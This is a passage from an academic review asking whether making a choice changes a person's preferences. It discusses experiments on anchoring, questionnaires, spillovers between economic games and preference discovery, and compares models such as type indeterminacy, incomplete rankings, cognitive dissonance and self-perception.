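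Even this may be too high. Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the six preregistered studies, which included more than half of all the participants, averaged −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). The 37 studies without preregistration averaged 0.09. The largest preregistered study tested a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening on nearly 40,000 people in Scotland. But studies with a low risk of bias by the reviewers' general criteria still averaged 0.07, and results varied considerably between behaviours. The effect was 0.50 for flossing, from only two studies, and 0.21 for physical activity, from five.

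Partial stability could still hold if the average effect is near zero, because a question that is compatible with the later decision would not change how many people are vaccinated. A positive effect could also occur under complete stability, because a questionnaire can remind people to make an appointment they already wanted.

### An arbitrary first price

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness, in which an arbitrary number influences the first price a person names, and the prices she names later are consistent with that first price.

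In one experiment, 55 business students said whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay an average of $16. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, a less valuable accessory.

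In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. Everyone then stated how much money they would want to hear it again. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, so an observer who saw only one group would have thought that its members had ordinary, stable preferences.

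This looks like a value that was indefinite until someone asked about it. But the price in the question may have influenced people whether or not they answered. Testing this would require another group that saw the same number without having to say yes or no.

The effect has also been difficult to reproduce at its original size. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite two later papers as reasons for caution. In a 2012 paper, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on the prices people named for ordinary goods and lotteries. In a 2014 paper, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise and found a much smaller effect than the original.

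### How large the effects are, and how long they last

| What varied at random | When researchers measured the effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or rejecting a lottery when the answer was obvious (Alós-Ferrer and Granic) | Within minutes | 0.03 more choices out of eight |
| Which face people received as their choice (Johansson and colleagues) | Later in the session | d = 0.73 in the final ratings |
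| Choosing or only clicking (Kvam and colleagues) | Within about a minute | At most d = 0.32 for gift cards and 0.13 for gambles, in both directions |
| Feeling free to refuse an essay (Vaidis and colleagues) | Straight after writing | d = −0.03 |
| Arguing for a policy or writing about other topics (Vaidis and colleagues) | Straight after writing | d = 0.26 |
| Answering health questions, preregistered trials only (Miles and colleagues) | Mostly after three or six months | d = −0.02 |

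In the large preregistered experiments, neither an obvious choice nor a feeling of freedom had a detectable effect on later preferences. The largest effect in the table comes from an experiment in which 40 people received false information about their choices and then had to defend it. Arguing for a policy had a smaller but well-established effect, which did not depend on feeling free to refuse. Having to give reasons for an option therefore seems to matter more than just choosing it.

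There is little evidence about how long these effects last. Most of these experiments measured preferences within the same session, so they can't show whether an effect lasted until the next day. In the choice-blindness experiment with faces mentioned earlier, ratings did not differ after two weeks. The health trials followed people for much longer, but a change in intention that lasted an hour would usually have disappeared before people could act on it.

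None of these designs randomises the result of a choice that a person knowingly makes between two tempting options. Researchers can control the result only by making one option clearly better, hiding the options or misleading people about what they chose. Comparing choosing with clicking gets closest to testing whether a difficult choice changes the chooser, because people face a real trade-off and make the decision themselves.

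## Testing whether one game changes how people play the next

In most of the experiments so far, people chose between things such as laptops, snacks or lotteries. In a game, what a person gets also depends on what somebody else chooses, so each player has a reason to care about the other's type. In Harsanyi's framework, a player can learn about an opponent's type but can't change it. If choosing changes the chooser, however, a player's move affects her own type later in the game as well as what she earns. She can also influence her opponent's type by deciding which choices the opponent faces.

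*Endogenous preferences in games with type indeterminate players* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2010) gives an example in which Alice wants her subordinate Bob to join a new project, but first has to give him a legal case. A standard case needs only routine treatment, while an intricate one requires Bob to choose between routine and inventive treatment, and that choice settles whether he likes a challenge. If Bob then joins the project, Alice's payoff is 100 after a standard case, 120 after an intricate case he treated as routine, and 170 after one he treated inventively. If he refuses, she gets nothing.

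If Bob's type is fixed, the case Alice gives him doesn't affect whether he joins, so she should always choose the intricate one. In the example, though, Bob is undecided about challenges, and his attitude to them is incompatible with his attitude to the project. A standard case leaves him undecided, and he joins with probability 0.96. An intricate case removes the interference term, which lowers the probability to 0.48. Alice expects 96 from the standard case and 69.6 from the intricate one, so she gives him the standard case to keep him undecided.

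The numbers are invented, and the same choice would be best for Alice in a classical model where intricate cases make people less willing to take on new projects. Lambert-Mogiliansky leaves open whether a broader class of classical games could reproduce such results. In *Games with Type Indeterminate Players*, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Martinez-Martinez develop a general framework for these games, in which every decision point acts as a measurement.

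### One game with three possible types

Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2018), in *TI-games I*, apply the idea to a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player has three possible types:

- an unconditional cooperator, who always cooperates;
- a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if the other player is likely enough to do so;
- a defector, who always defects.

The conditional cooperator gets 10 if both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 6 if only the other player does, and 8 if both defect. If the other player cooperates with probability p, she expects 10p from cooperating and 6p + 8(1 − p) from defecting. She therefore cooperates if p is more than two-thirds.

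Player 1 has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three types, and player 2 has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Player 1 is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.7, which is enough to make player 2's conditional type cooperate. Player 2 therefore cooperates with probability 0.8, which is enough to make player 1's conditional type cooperate too. As a result, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.9.

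Harsanyi's model gives the same probabilities, because Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky assume that a player works out the best reply for each of her three possible types. Player 1 knows her type before she moves in Harsanyi's model and discovers it by moving in theirs, but someone observing a single simultaneous game can't tell which has happened.

### A promise to somebody else

The models can differ if player 1 makes another choice first. Suppose she meets a third player, and each decides whether to make a non-binding promise to cooperate with the other in a later game. Player 2 knows they met but not what happened, so he learns nothing new about her.

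If types are fixed, the meeting does not change player 1's game with player 2. Player 1 already knew her own type, her payoffs are the same, and player 2 has no reason to revise his expectations.

Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky also describe three possible types for the promise game. The honest type never makes a promise that she could break without penalty. The sincere type promises only if she expects the third player to cooperate. The opportunist always promises. The promise game and the main game are incompatible, so each promise type is a superposition of the types in the main game.

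The paper adds the restrictions that the honest type has no defector component and the opportunist has no unconditional-cooperator component. These restrictions have a further consequence that the paper doesn't mention. Because the honest and opportunist arrows must be at right angles, one of the two types must also have no conditional-cooperator component. If that is the opportunist, she is simply the defector, and no interference can occur. So the promise game can have an effect only if the honest type is identical to the unconditional cooperator.

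The other two promise types then lie in the same plane as the conditional cooperator and the defector. In that plane, player 1's coordinates are √0.2 = 0.447 for the conditional cooperator and √0.1 = 0.316 for the defector. Let the sincere arrow lie 20 degrees from the conditional cooperator, on the side towards the defector, with the opportunist arrow at right angles to it. Player 1's coordinates along these two arrows are 0.528 and 0.144. Multiplying each by that arrow's own defector coordinate (0.342 and 0.940) gives 0.181 and 0.136. Without the promise game, she defects with probability

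(0.181 + 0.136)² = 0.10.

Now suppose that the third player is tough, meaning that he is almost certain to defect. The sincere type won't promise him anything, but the opportunist will. The decision therefore separates the two types, and the probability that player 1 later defects against player 2 becomes

0.181² + 0.136² = 0.05.

At a different angle, the effect can go the other way:

| Angle of the sincere arrow | Promises the tough player | Later defects against player 2 |
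|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees away from the defector | 20% | 19% |
| 0 degrees | 10% | 10% |
| 20 degrees towards the defector | 2% | 5% |
| 45 degrees towards the defector | 1% | 15% |

Across all angles, the defection rate can range from 5 to 20 per cent. Defection falls when the interference term is positive, because the promise game removes that term. The preprint states this condition the wrong way round.

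If the third player is soft, meaning almost certain to cooperate, the sincere type also promises. The decision then separates only the honest type from the other two. The honest type never defects, so she contributes nothing to the interference. The sincere and opportunist types remain combined in the same proportions as before, and player 1 still defects with probability 0.10. In general, a promise game has no effect on defection if it does not separate the types that interfere.

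Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky offer this as a possible reason why promises that players can break without penalty affect behaviour. But in the 20-degree example, 98 per cent of players decline to promise, and only 3 per cent of those defect. Of the 2 per cent who promise, 88 per cent defect. The increase in cooperation therefore comes from players who declined to promise it, which fits poorly with the ordinary idea that people cooperate because they have given their word.

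### Cooperating, making an offer, and deciding again

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky suggest a more direct test for incompatible choices in games. A group of people plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against anonymous opponents, and those who cooperate do so again when asked to choose again immediately. Everyone then makes an offer in an Ultimatum Game, either keeping 9 and giving 1 or keeping 4 and giving 6. If a significant share of those who had cooperated defect when they return to the Prisoner's Dilemma, that would suggest the choices in the two games are incompatible.

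Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky imagine a player who feels torn between trust and the fear of exploitation. She decides to trust and cooperates. But deciding to trust doesn't settle which offer she should make, so she feels torn again, and choosing the selfish offer unsettles her earlier decision. They accept that other psychological explanations would fit equally well.

These results are hypothetical. The only data cited come from an unpublished University of Exeter experiment in which two groups played the two games in opposite orders and the first choice affected the second. This is evidence of an order effect, but it does not show whether people return to their original choice.

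### Success in an easier game

*Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) tested whether success in one game makes people more cooperative in the next. In the first game, two players each picked a number from 1 to 7. They earned $1.30 each if both picked 7 and $0.70 each if both picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while her partner picked 1 earned only $0.10. A player can't gain by picking a lower number when her partner picks 7, so the only difficulty is coordinating.

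The second game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same seven numbers. Each player earned $2.10 if both picked 7 and $1.50 if both picked 1, but each could earn more by picking a lower number, whatever her partner did. Players kept the same partner throughout and played each game five times.

Of the 24 people who played the coordination game first, 71 per cent picked 7 in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another 20 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma in both halves of the experiment. Of these, 15 per cent picked 7 in the first round of the first half, and 30 per cent did in the first round of the second half.

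This is a large effect, but people with fixed preferences could produce it. Before the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 20 of the 24 guessed that their partner would pick 7. In the comparison group, 7 of the 20 guessed this the first time and 10 the second. A conditional cooperator who has just watched her partner pick 7 several times has good reason to cooperate, even if her preferences haven't changed. Even a selfish player can gain by cooperating in the early rounds if doing so keeps her partner cooperating. By the fifth round, 15 of the 24 were picking 1.

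Camerer and Knez interpret the effect as precedent, in which both players learn what to expect from their shared history. The effect seems to depend on the two games looking alike. When the Prisoner's Dilemma offered only the numbers 1 to 3, 50 per cent chose the most cooperative option after the coordination game, compared with 29 and 42 per cent in the two halves of a comparison group, but the differences were not significant. If the first game had made people value cooperation more, renumbering the options should not have mattered much. However, the people who played the coordination game before this version were students in Chicago, and the comparison group was from the California Institute of Technology, so differences between the students could have hidden an effect.

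In a second experiment, with groups of three, 11 of the 15 people whose groups had coordinated on 7 then picked 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 4 of the 18 whose groups had not. Camerer and Knez also cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which people cooperated 16 per cent of the time if none of their eight previous coordination games had ended with both players choosing the best option, and 65 per cent of the time if all eight had. Both comparisons have the same selection problem as the free-choice experiments. The experimenters did not randomly assign who would coordinate successfully, and a cooperative person is more likely both to help her group coordinate and to cooperate later.

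### New partners and new games

If people carry over only what they have learned about a partner, the effect should disappear when they get a new partner. In *Cooperation Spillovers in Coordination Games*, people first played a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice, and then a harder one in which payoffs depended on the lowest choice. Cooperation carried over to the harder game even when the group's members changed, though less strongly than when they stayed the same. This could happen without a change in preferences, because someone who has seen some strangers cooperate may expect the same of others.

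In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018), 168 participants played one set of long games and one set of short games, changing partners after every game. After each round, a long game had a 7/8 chance of continuing and a short game had a 1/8 chance. Cooperating can earn players more in long games, where they can reward cooperation and punish defection, but it usually doesn't in short games.

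People adapted quickly. When they moved from short games to long ones, the cooperation rate rose at once from 18 to 55 per cent. When they moved from long to short, it fell only from 48 to 40 per cent at first, then kept falling. People cooperated about as much in their first short game whether or not they had already played the long ones, so this initial cooperation may have come from habits they brought to the laboratory. Across all the short games, people who had played the long games first cooperated less than those who had not. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the long and short games made it clearer that cooperation would not pay in the short ones.

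A Dictator Game can help rule out expectations as an explanation. One player divides some money and the other has no say, so the first doesn't need to predict what the second will do. Arechar and colleagues describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, in which people gave more after repeated games that favoured cooperation than after games that favoured defection. Peysakhovich and Rand propose that people develop habits that suit their environment and then apply them elsewhere. Such habits are part of a person's type, so this would be a change in type. But others also treated people differently in the two environments, so we can't attribute the change to people's own choices.

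In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, people gave an average of about 25 units out of 100 before the repeated games and about 19 at the end, whichever kind of game they had played last. Everyone had played both kinds by then, so the result shows only that the order made no difference. Without a group that skipped the repeated games, we can't tell what caused the drop.

Bednar and Page (2018) suggest in *When Order Affects Performance* that people start in a new setting with behaviour they learned in a similar one, then learn what works. This fits the brief carry-over in these experiments, and it means that the order of settings can affect behaviour even if what people want stays the same. In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (Liu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018), people played one game for 100 rounds with each of two partners. When they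 switched to a new game with one of those partners, they applied strategies from the old game. Because the partner was the same, precedent could also explain this.

In Goerg, Himmler and König's (2024) *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, people who saw someone break a norm became more likely to break other norms, especially similar ones. The effect could spread to less similar norms if people first had a chance to break the observed norm themselves. Their own decisions may therefore matter, although the effect of deciding is hard to separate from the effect of having the opportunity to decide.

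### Two games at once

Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, had people play two different games at the same time against different opponents. How people played one game depended on what the other game was. Games in which people behaved predictably had more influence on games in which behaviour varied than the reverse.

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) describes an experiment with 316 students that compared playing one repeated game with playing two. In the game with the greater benefit from cooperation, players could give up 2 points so that another player received 4. They cooperated 78.6 per cent of the time when this was their only game, 60.5 per cent when they played a second game with the same partner, and 62.4 per cent when the second game was with someone else.

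Reciprocity explains some of the students' behaviour. When they had the same partner in both games, they cooperated in one game about 90 per cent of the time if the partner had just cooperated in both, but only 65 per cent if the partner had defected in the other. When they had different partners, the figures were 86 and 84 per cent. Students who defected in one game because of what happened in the other were therefore mostly responding to a defection by the same partner.

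Reciprocity doesn't explain why playing two games with different partners also reduced cooperation. Cooperation was already lower in the first round, before anyone could respond to a partner, though only two of the four first-round differences were significant. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people see playing two games as a different kind of task from playing one. Simultaneous games are a poor test of partial stability, whose predictions are about the order of choices.

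### A questionnaire before a game

An experiment in which partners have made no earlier moves avoids most of these problems. Todorova (2012), in *Quantum Risk Preferences in a Laboratory Experiment*, discusses one in which two groups played a coordination game once. One group first answered three questions about their attitude to risk. In the game, the risky option paid 200 if the other player also chose it and nothing otherwise, while the safe option paid 150 or 125.

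Of the 56 people who went straight to the game, 34 per cent chose the safe option, compared with 50 per cent of the 54 who answered the questionnaire first. In separate groups, the questionnaire showed no effect on people's beliefs about what others would choose. Precedent, reciprocity and learning about a partner therefore can't easily explain the difference.

The evidence is still weak. The reported p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.09. The questionnaire may also have drawn attention to the risk. Todorova shows that the difference is possible if the questionnaire and the game are incompatible, but this model was developed after the result and does not predict which way people's choices will shift.

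The model does have a consequence that researchers could check. It treats each answer as a single arrow, so if a share g of those who call themselves risk-averse choose the safe option, a share 1 − g of the others must do so. If a is the share who call themselves risk-averse, the overall share choosing the safe option after the questionnaire is

ag + (1 − a)(1 − g).

This equals one-half only if a or g is one-half. So either half of the participants called themselves risk-averse, or their answers were unrelated to what they chose next. The paper does not report the game choices separately for each questionnaire answer. With only 54 people, the true share could also differ considerably from one-half.

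### Whether cooperative people stay cooperative

*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that willingness to cooperate was stable across settings and over time in a sample of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. If every game substantially changed people's social preferences, their behaviour in one game should instead have been a poor guide to their behaviour in others.

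This stability does not extend to all social behaviour. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* compares 15 decisions from economic games. People who gave more in one game tended to give, trust or cooperate more in others, and people who punished in one game tended to punish in others. But punishment was mostly unrelated or negatively related to giving, trust and cooperation. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* also identifies separate general preferences for cooperation and punishment across a large set of games played for money. So someone who gives generously in a Dictator Game and then accepts an unfair offer, instead of rejecting it to punish the proposer, has not necessarily changed between the two games.

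A stable preference may also affect behavior in only some games. In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, people who gave something in the first Dictator Game cooperated more than others in short games, but not in long ones. In long games, selfish people also have a reason to cooperate, so generosity makes less difference.

These findings count against large, random changes after every choice, but they do not rule out partial stability, because incompatible choices can still be strongly correlated. In the 20-degree example, 88 per cent of those who promise later defect, compared with 3 per cent of those who don't, even though the promise game halves the overall defection rate. Like the retest correlations discussed earlier, a correlation between games also may not show a change that affects everyone equally.

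### Predictions that still need a test

Nobody seems to have run the promise experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to play the main game directly, after a promise game with a tough third player, or after one with a soft third player. The second player should know nothing about the promises. A fourth group should learn that the third player is tough but not decide whether to promise. This group is needed because meeting an uncooperative person could by itself lower people's expectations of the next one.

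If types are fixed and expectations don't change, all the groups should defect equally often. The indeterminate model predicts an effect only in the promise game with the tough player. Because the angle is unknown, either an increase or a decrease in defection would fit the model, but the model does limit the size of the effect. In the 20-degree example, 1.8 per cent of people promise and then defect, and 3.3 per cent decline and then defect. If everyone starts with the same type and the coordinates are real numbers, the model then allows only two defection rates among people who skip the promise game, 10 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Because so few people promise, the experiment would need a large sample.

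Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's sequence also seems to lack a published test. A test would need a comparison group that spent the same amount of time on something unrelated between the two Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players should not learn their opponents' choices until the end, or they could defect in the second game because of what their opponents did in the first.

No experiment seems to have tested Alice's strategy either. Researchers would first have to find a decision that changes how people respond to a later request without giving them information or changing their mood. They could then check whether people who depend on the response avoid making others take that decision first.

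## Choosing a model of why the preference moved

Suppose a well-controlled test shows that buying the Toshiba made a shopper more likely to choose it again. The test rules out selection and chance, but it doesn't show what changed. She may have found out how much she likes the Toshiba, made up her mind about something she had left open, talked herself into liking it, or just remembered what she picked last time. These explanations often predict different later choices, so asking her a few more questions can help an observer tell them apart.

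### Discovering a taste that was already there

The explanation closest to complete stability is that she had a fixed taste all along but did not know it. Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, give it a simple form. Each good has a fixed true value v to the chooser, but until she tries it she has only a guess,

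g = v + ε,

where ε is a random error. Once she has tried the good, she knows v.

To see what choices would look like under this rule, Delaney and colleagues had 646 people shop online for imaginary fruits. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, and bread was always worth 65. Suppose a fruit is worth 60 but the shopper guesses 70. She buys it instead of bread, is disappointed, and goes back to bread, which an observer would record as a reversal. If another fruit is worth 75 but she guesses 55, she may never try it.

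Most reversals occurred in the early rounds, and people gradually stopped trying new fruits before they had tried them all. They also became too pessimistic about the fruits on average, because trying a fruit corrected an optimistic guess, but people often avoided fruits they were pessimistic about and so didn't correct those guesses.

The researchers assigned the values, so the experiment can't show that real tastes are fixed. It does show that stable choices are weak evidence that people know their own preferences. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same researchers, concludes that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily on what the chooser truly prefers. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) adds that firms, digital platforms and policymakers often design the experiences from which people learn. Two people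 with the same tastes could therefore settle into different habits.

A shift before anyone has tried the goods counts against discovery. This makes it harder to explain the free-choice results by discovery, since people usually rate the items again before using any of them. Discovery also implies that people who have thoroughly tried the same goods will have the same preferences on average, whatever order they tried them in. A lasting difference would suggest that experience had shaped their tastes. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) treat such acquired tastes as separate from discovery, and distinguish both from habits, which can form without any change in preferences.

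### Filling in an incomplete ranking

Perhaps the shopper had no taste to discover, because she had not ranked the two laptops at all. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, describe someone who starts with no rankings and fills them in. Her rankings are transitive at every stage, each new stage adds exactly one pair, and she never loses a ranking she already has:

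if x ≻ y at stage t, then x ≻ y at stage t + 1.

A set of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so she has a complete ranking of three laptops after three stages and of four laptops after six.

The rule of adding one pair at a time is strict. If she has ranked the Toshiba over the Compaq, she cannot next rank the Compaq over the Dell, because transitivity would add the Toshiba over the Dell at the same stage. Buying the Toshiba from a menu of three also settles two comparisons at once. Abul Naga and Papi discuss a looser version that suits actual choices better, in which a stage can add several pairs or none.

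In their theory, a person can add a ranking by learning, without making a choice, for example by attending a lecture, seeing persuasive marketing or becoming aware of a social norm. To explain a shift that a choice caused, we must also assume that choosing between two options ranks them.

Completion closely resembles partial stability under that assumption. As a possible extension, Abul Naga and Papi suggest starting with an equal probability for every complete ranking and updating the probabilities as the person ranks more pairs. A partially stable chooser with equal weights on all the rankings would behave the same way, as long as her choices were compatible.

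The two theories differ when choices are incompatible. Under completion, a settled ranking stays settled whatever the shopper does next, but under partial stability, deciding whether a laptop is a tool or a luxury can reopen her preference for the Compaq over the Dell. A reversal of a settled ranking therefore counts against completion. The observer has to check that the ranking was settled, because a shopper who must choose between two laptops she hasn't ranked might pick either. Abul Naga and Papi expect that experiments may find more erratic behaviour than their axioms allow.

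Their prediction is clearer when people can postpone a choice. Suppose a person picks an item only if she ranks it above everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Since she never loses a ranking, once she can choose from a menu, she should never defer on it later.

### Telling indecision from indifference

Someone who thinks two laptops are equally good might also pick either, so an observer needs a way to tell whether she is indifferent or unable to compare them. A small bonus can help, such as a £5 voucher with the Toshiba. The voucher should make her choose the Toshiba if she is indifferent, but it may make no difference if she cannot compare the laptops.

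*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment in which Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this idea. People could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose between the two a week later. An indifferent person would take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted giving it up as a sign of incomplete preferences, though someone might also give it up because she expects to know more in a week.

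Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments in which deferring a choice could cost money. People saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, while another could answer "I'm not choosing now" and risk a fee of £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. An indifferent person has no reason to risk this fee, since she would be happy with any headset on the menu. Yet about a third of the 154 people who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half the menus.

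In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before making their final choice, so they may have deferred to get information. The second experiment removed this opportunity, and people deferred about as often.

Of the people who could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves when they did choose, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass the same test, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

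"Complete and Partial Stability of Preferences: Does Making a Choice Change the Chooser?" also compares two models of the people who deferred. Incomplete preferences fitted better than a complete ranking for 81 per cent of them, and fitted perfectly for 30 per cent. The comparison was not demanding, because a complete ranking never allows deferral and so every deferral counted as an error.

People did not defer less as the session went on, so there is no sign that considering the headsets was enough to complete their rankings. But among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each menu. Choosing may have helped them rank the headsets, which would fit completion, but they could also have improved through practice or by remembering earlier choices. Each menu appeared only once, so the experiment could not test whether people ever later defer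 on a menu they had already chosen from.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) instead measured indifference by letting 138 people select more than one item from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who selected everything on a menu could receive one of the items at random, so people with a favourite had a reason not to select everything. For 100 people, each person's choices came close to fitting a complete ranking that allowed ties, and 83 per cent of these rankings contained at least one tie.

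Some of these ties could be gaps in preference, because someone who cannot compare two gift cards might also select both. Transitivity is a further check. If she is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, she must be indifferent between a and c. But if she cannot compare b with either a or c, she could still prefer a to c.

### Justifying what one has done

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to workers in dangerous jobs, who can feel better about the work by underestimating the danger. Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, gives a more general version that adds only one parameter to the standard theory of rational choice. Between one decision and the next, a person adopts the belief μ that maximises

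θU(μ) − D(μ‖μ₁).

Here μ₁ is her original belief, and U(μ) is how good her earlier decision looks under the new belief μ, including its later consequences. D measures how far μ is from μ₁, and θ is the strength of her wish to think well of her decision. If θ is zero, her belief stays the same.

In Yang's example, a worker thinks a chemical at a plant is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Working there is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, an average of −1. During a recession, being out of work is worth −4, so he takes the job. He plans to quit when the economy recovers and leaving is worth 0. But he will stay if by then he thinks the chance that the chemical is poisonous is below one-third.

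Suppose he gives both periods equal weight. If he stays, his total payoff is 4 if the chemical is safe and −8 if it is poisonous, a difference of 12. The formula multiplies the odds of poison by e^(−12θ). If θ is 0.1, the probability he assigns to poison falls from 50 to 23 per cent, and he stays. With the same tastes but a θ of 0.05, his belief changes too little to keep him there, and he quits as planned.

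The model also limits what self-justification can do. If a plan is best under the worker's original belief, and would still be best if he were certain the chemical was safe, the model predicts that he will stick to it. It would count against the model if he abandoned such a plan, or if he became more worried about the chemical after taking the job despite having learned nothing new.

Yang also uses the model to explain why people might distort their beliefs more after choosing freely, since a bad free choice reflects worse on their competence. The 39-laboratory replication did not find this difference. It did find that arguing for a policy made students support it more, which the basic model can explain.

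Changing beliefs is not the only way to become happier with a decision. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suggest that people choose a worldview, which then shapes how they judge their experiences. When considering a new worldview, a person looks at the option x that she would choose under it, and values the change at

(1 − λ) × (value of x under the new worldview) + λ × (value of x under the current one).

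A lower λ means a more flexible mindset. Suppose a thrifty shopper values a cheap laptop at 5 and a stylish one at 2. If she came to care about style, she would value the stylish one at 8 and the cheap one at 3. Coming to care about style and buying the stylish laptop is worth 8(1 − λ) + 2λ to her, or 8 − 6λ, while staying thrifty and buying the cheap one is worth 5. She therefore changes her worldview if λ is below one-half.

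If she has already bought a laptop and can't return it, x is the same under every worldview. She then does best to adopt whichever worldview values that laptop most, so she comes to like it, even though the model does not include discomfort.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that a naive chooser, who expects to keep her next worldview forever, cannot return to a worldview she has left while her options stay the same, because each change must bring her to a worldview under which she values her favourite option more than before. If she did switch back and forth among the same options, this version of the theory would be wrong. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes*, work out what choices would falsify a related model, in which people decide which attributes of the options should matter to them.

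Some preference changes may help people reach a decision rather than justify it, as Lee and Daunizeau propose in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*.

### Inferring or remembering a taste

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a different account of dissonance experiments, self-perception theory, in which people who are unsure of their own attitudes infer them from their behaviour, much as an observer would. Suppose a shopper thinks she is equally likely to prefer the Toshiba or the Compaq, and that she would buy the Toshiba 80 per cent of the time if she preferred it and 20 per cent of the time if she did not. Remembering that she bought it should raise the probability she assigns to preferring it from 50 to 80 per cent.

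The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have built models in which people with limited memories learn about themselves from past actions in this way. Yang objects that these models cannot explain why people change their attitudes after doing something almost everyone agrees to do. If 97 per cent of a policy's supporters and 95 per cent of its opponents would write an essay in its favour, writing one should raise a person's probability of being a supporter only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The models could still explain the change if people underestimate how much pressure they were under.

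Inference should matter less when people already know what they want. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers a heretic "Cake or Death?", a choice on which no experiment could change anyone's mind.

A person may also repeat a choice without inferring anything. If she remembers it and repeats it with probability r, and otherwise chooses the Toshiba with probability p, she buys it again with probability

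r + (1 − r)p.

Choice blindness supports explanations of this kind, because what people believed they had chosen seemed to influence them more than what they had actually chosen. So does the finding that choosing changed people's bids only for snacks whose outcome they correctly remembered. Young children's blind choices fit inference less well, since choosing between hidden toys reveals nothing about which one a child prefers.

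If a shift in preference remains after someone has forgotten her choice, simply recalling the choice cannot explain the shift. This is weaker evidence against self-perception, because she may have inferred from the choice what she liked and kept that conclusion after forgetting the choice.

### Comparing the predictions

The remaining explanation is that the shopper's preference was indeterminate and choosing settled it with as little disturbance as possible. A failure of the QQ equality would count against this explanation, as long as she answered the two questions back to back and they gave her no new information.

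| Explanation | Same question again at once | Order of two questions reversed | Back to the first question after a second | After forgetting the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Same answer, unless she has tried the item | Can matter until she has tried the goods | Same answer, unless the second choice gave her new experience | What she learned can remain |
| Completion | Same answer, once she has ranked the pair | Can matter | Same answer | The ranking remains |
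| Self-justification | Same answer, often with a stronger preference | Can matter, because each choice influences the next | Usually the same answer | The new belief can remain |
| Self-perception and memory | Same answer, if she remembers the first | Can matter, if she relies on her first answer | Same answer, if she remembers it | No effect from recall, though an earlier inference may last |
| Indeterminacy with partial stability | Same answer | Matters only if the questions are incompatible, and matching answers balance | May change if the questions are incompatible | The effect remains until an incompatible choice |

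The last entry assumes that forgetting a choice leaves the rest of a person's type unchanged. Since a type includes memories, the theory would need a separate account of forgetting to justify this.

Asking the first question again is the best way to distinguish partial stability from completion. But people may repeat an answer because they remember it, which is the A-B-A problem for partial stability. An observer could combine the last two tests by distracting a random half of the participants before repeating the first question. If memory explains the repeated answers, the distracted half should repeat theirs less often. Under completion, distraction should not change rankings that people have already settled.

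### Simplicity and fit

The simplest quantum-style models have few free parameters, so the common complaint that such models fit the data only because they have so many doesn't apply to them. When pollsters ask two yes-or-no questions in both orders, they get eight percentages. Six of these are free to vary, because the four in each order add up to 100. The single-arrow model with real coordinates is too rigid to fit all six, because it has only two adjustable angles, one for the person's starting type and one between the two questions.

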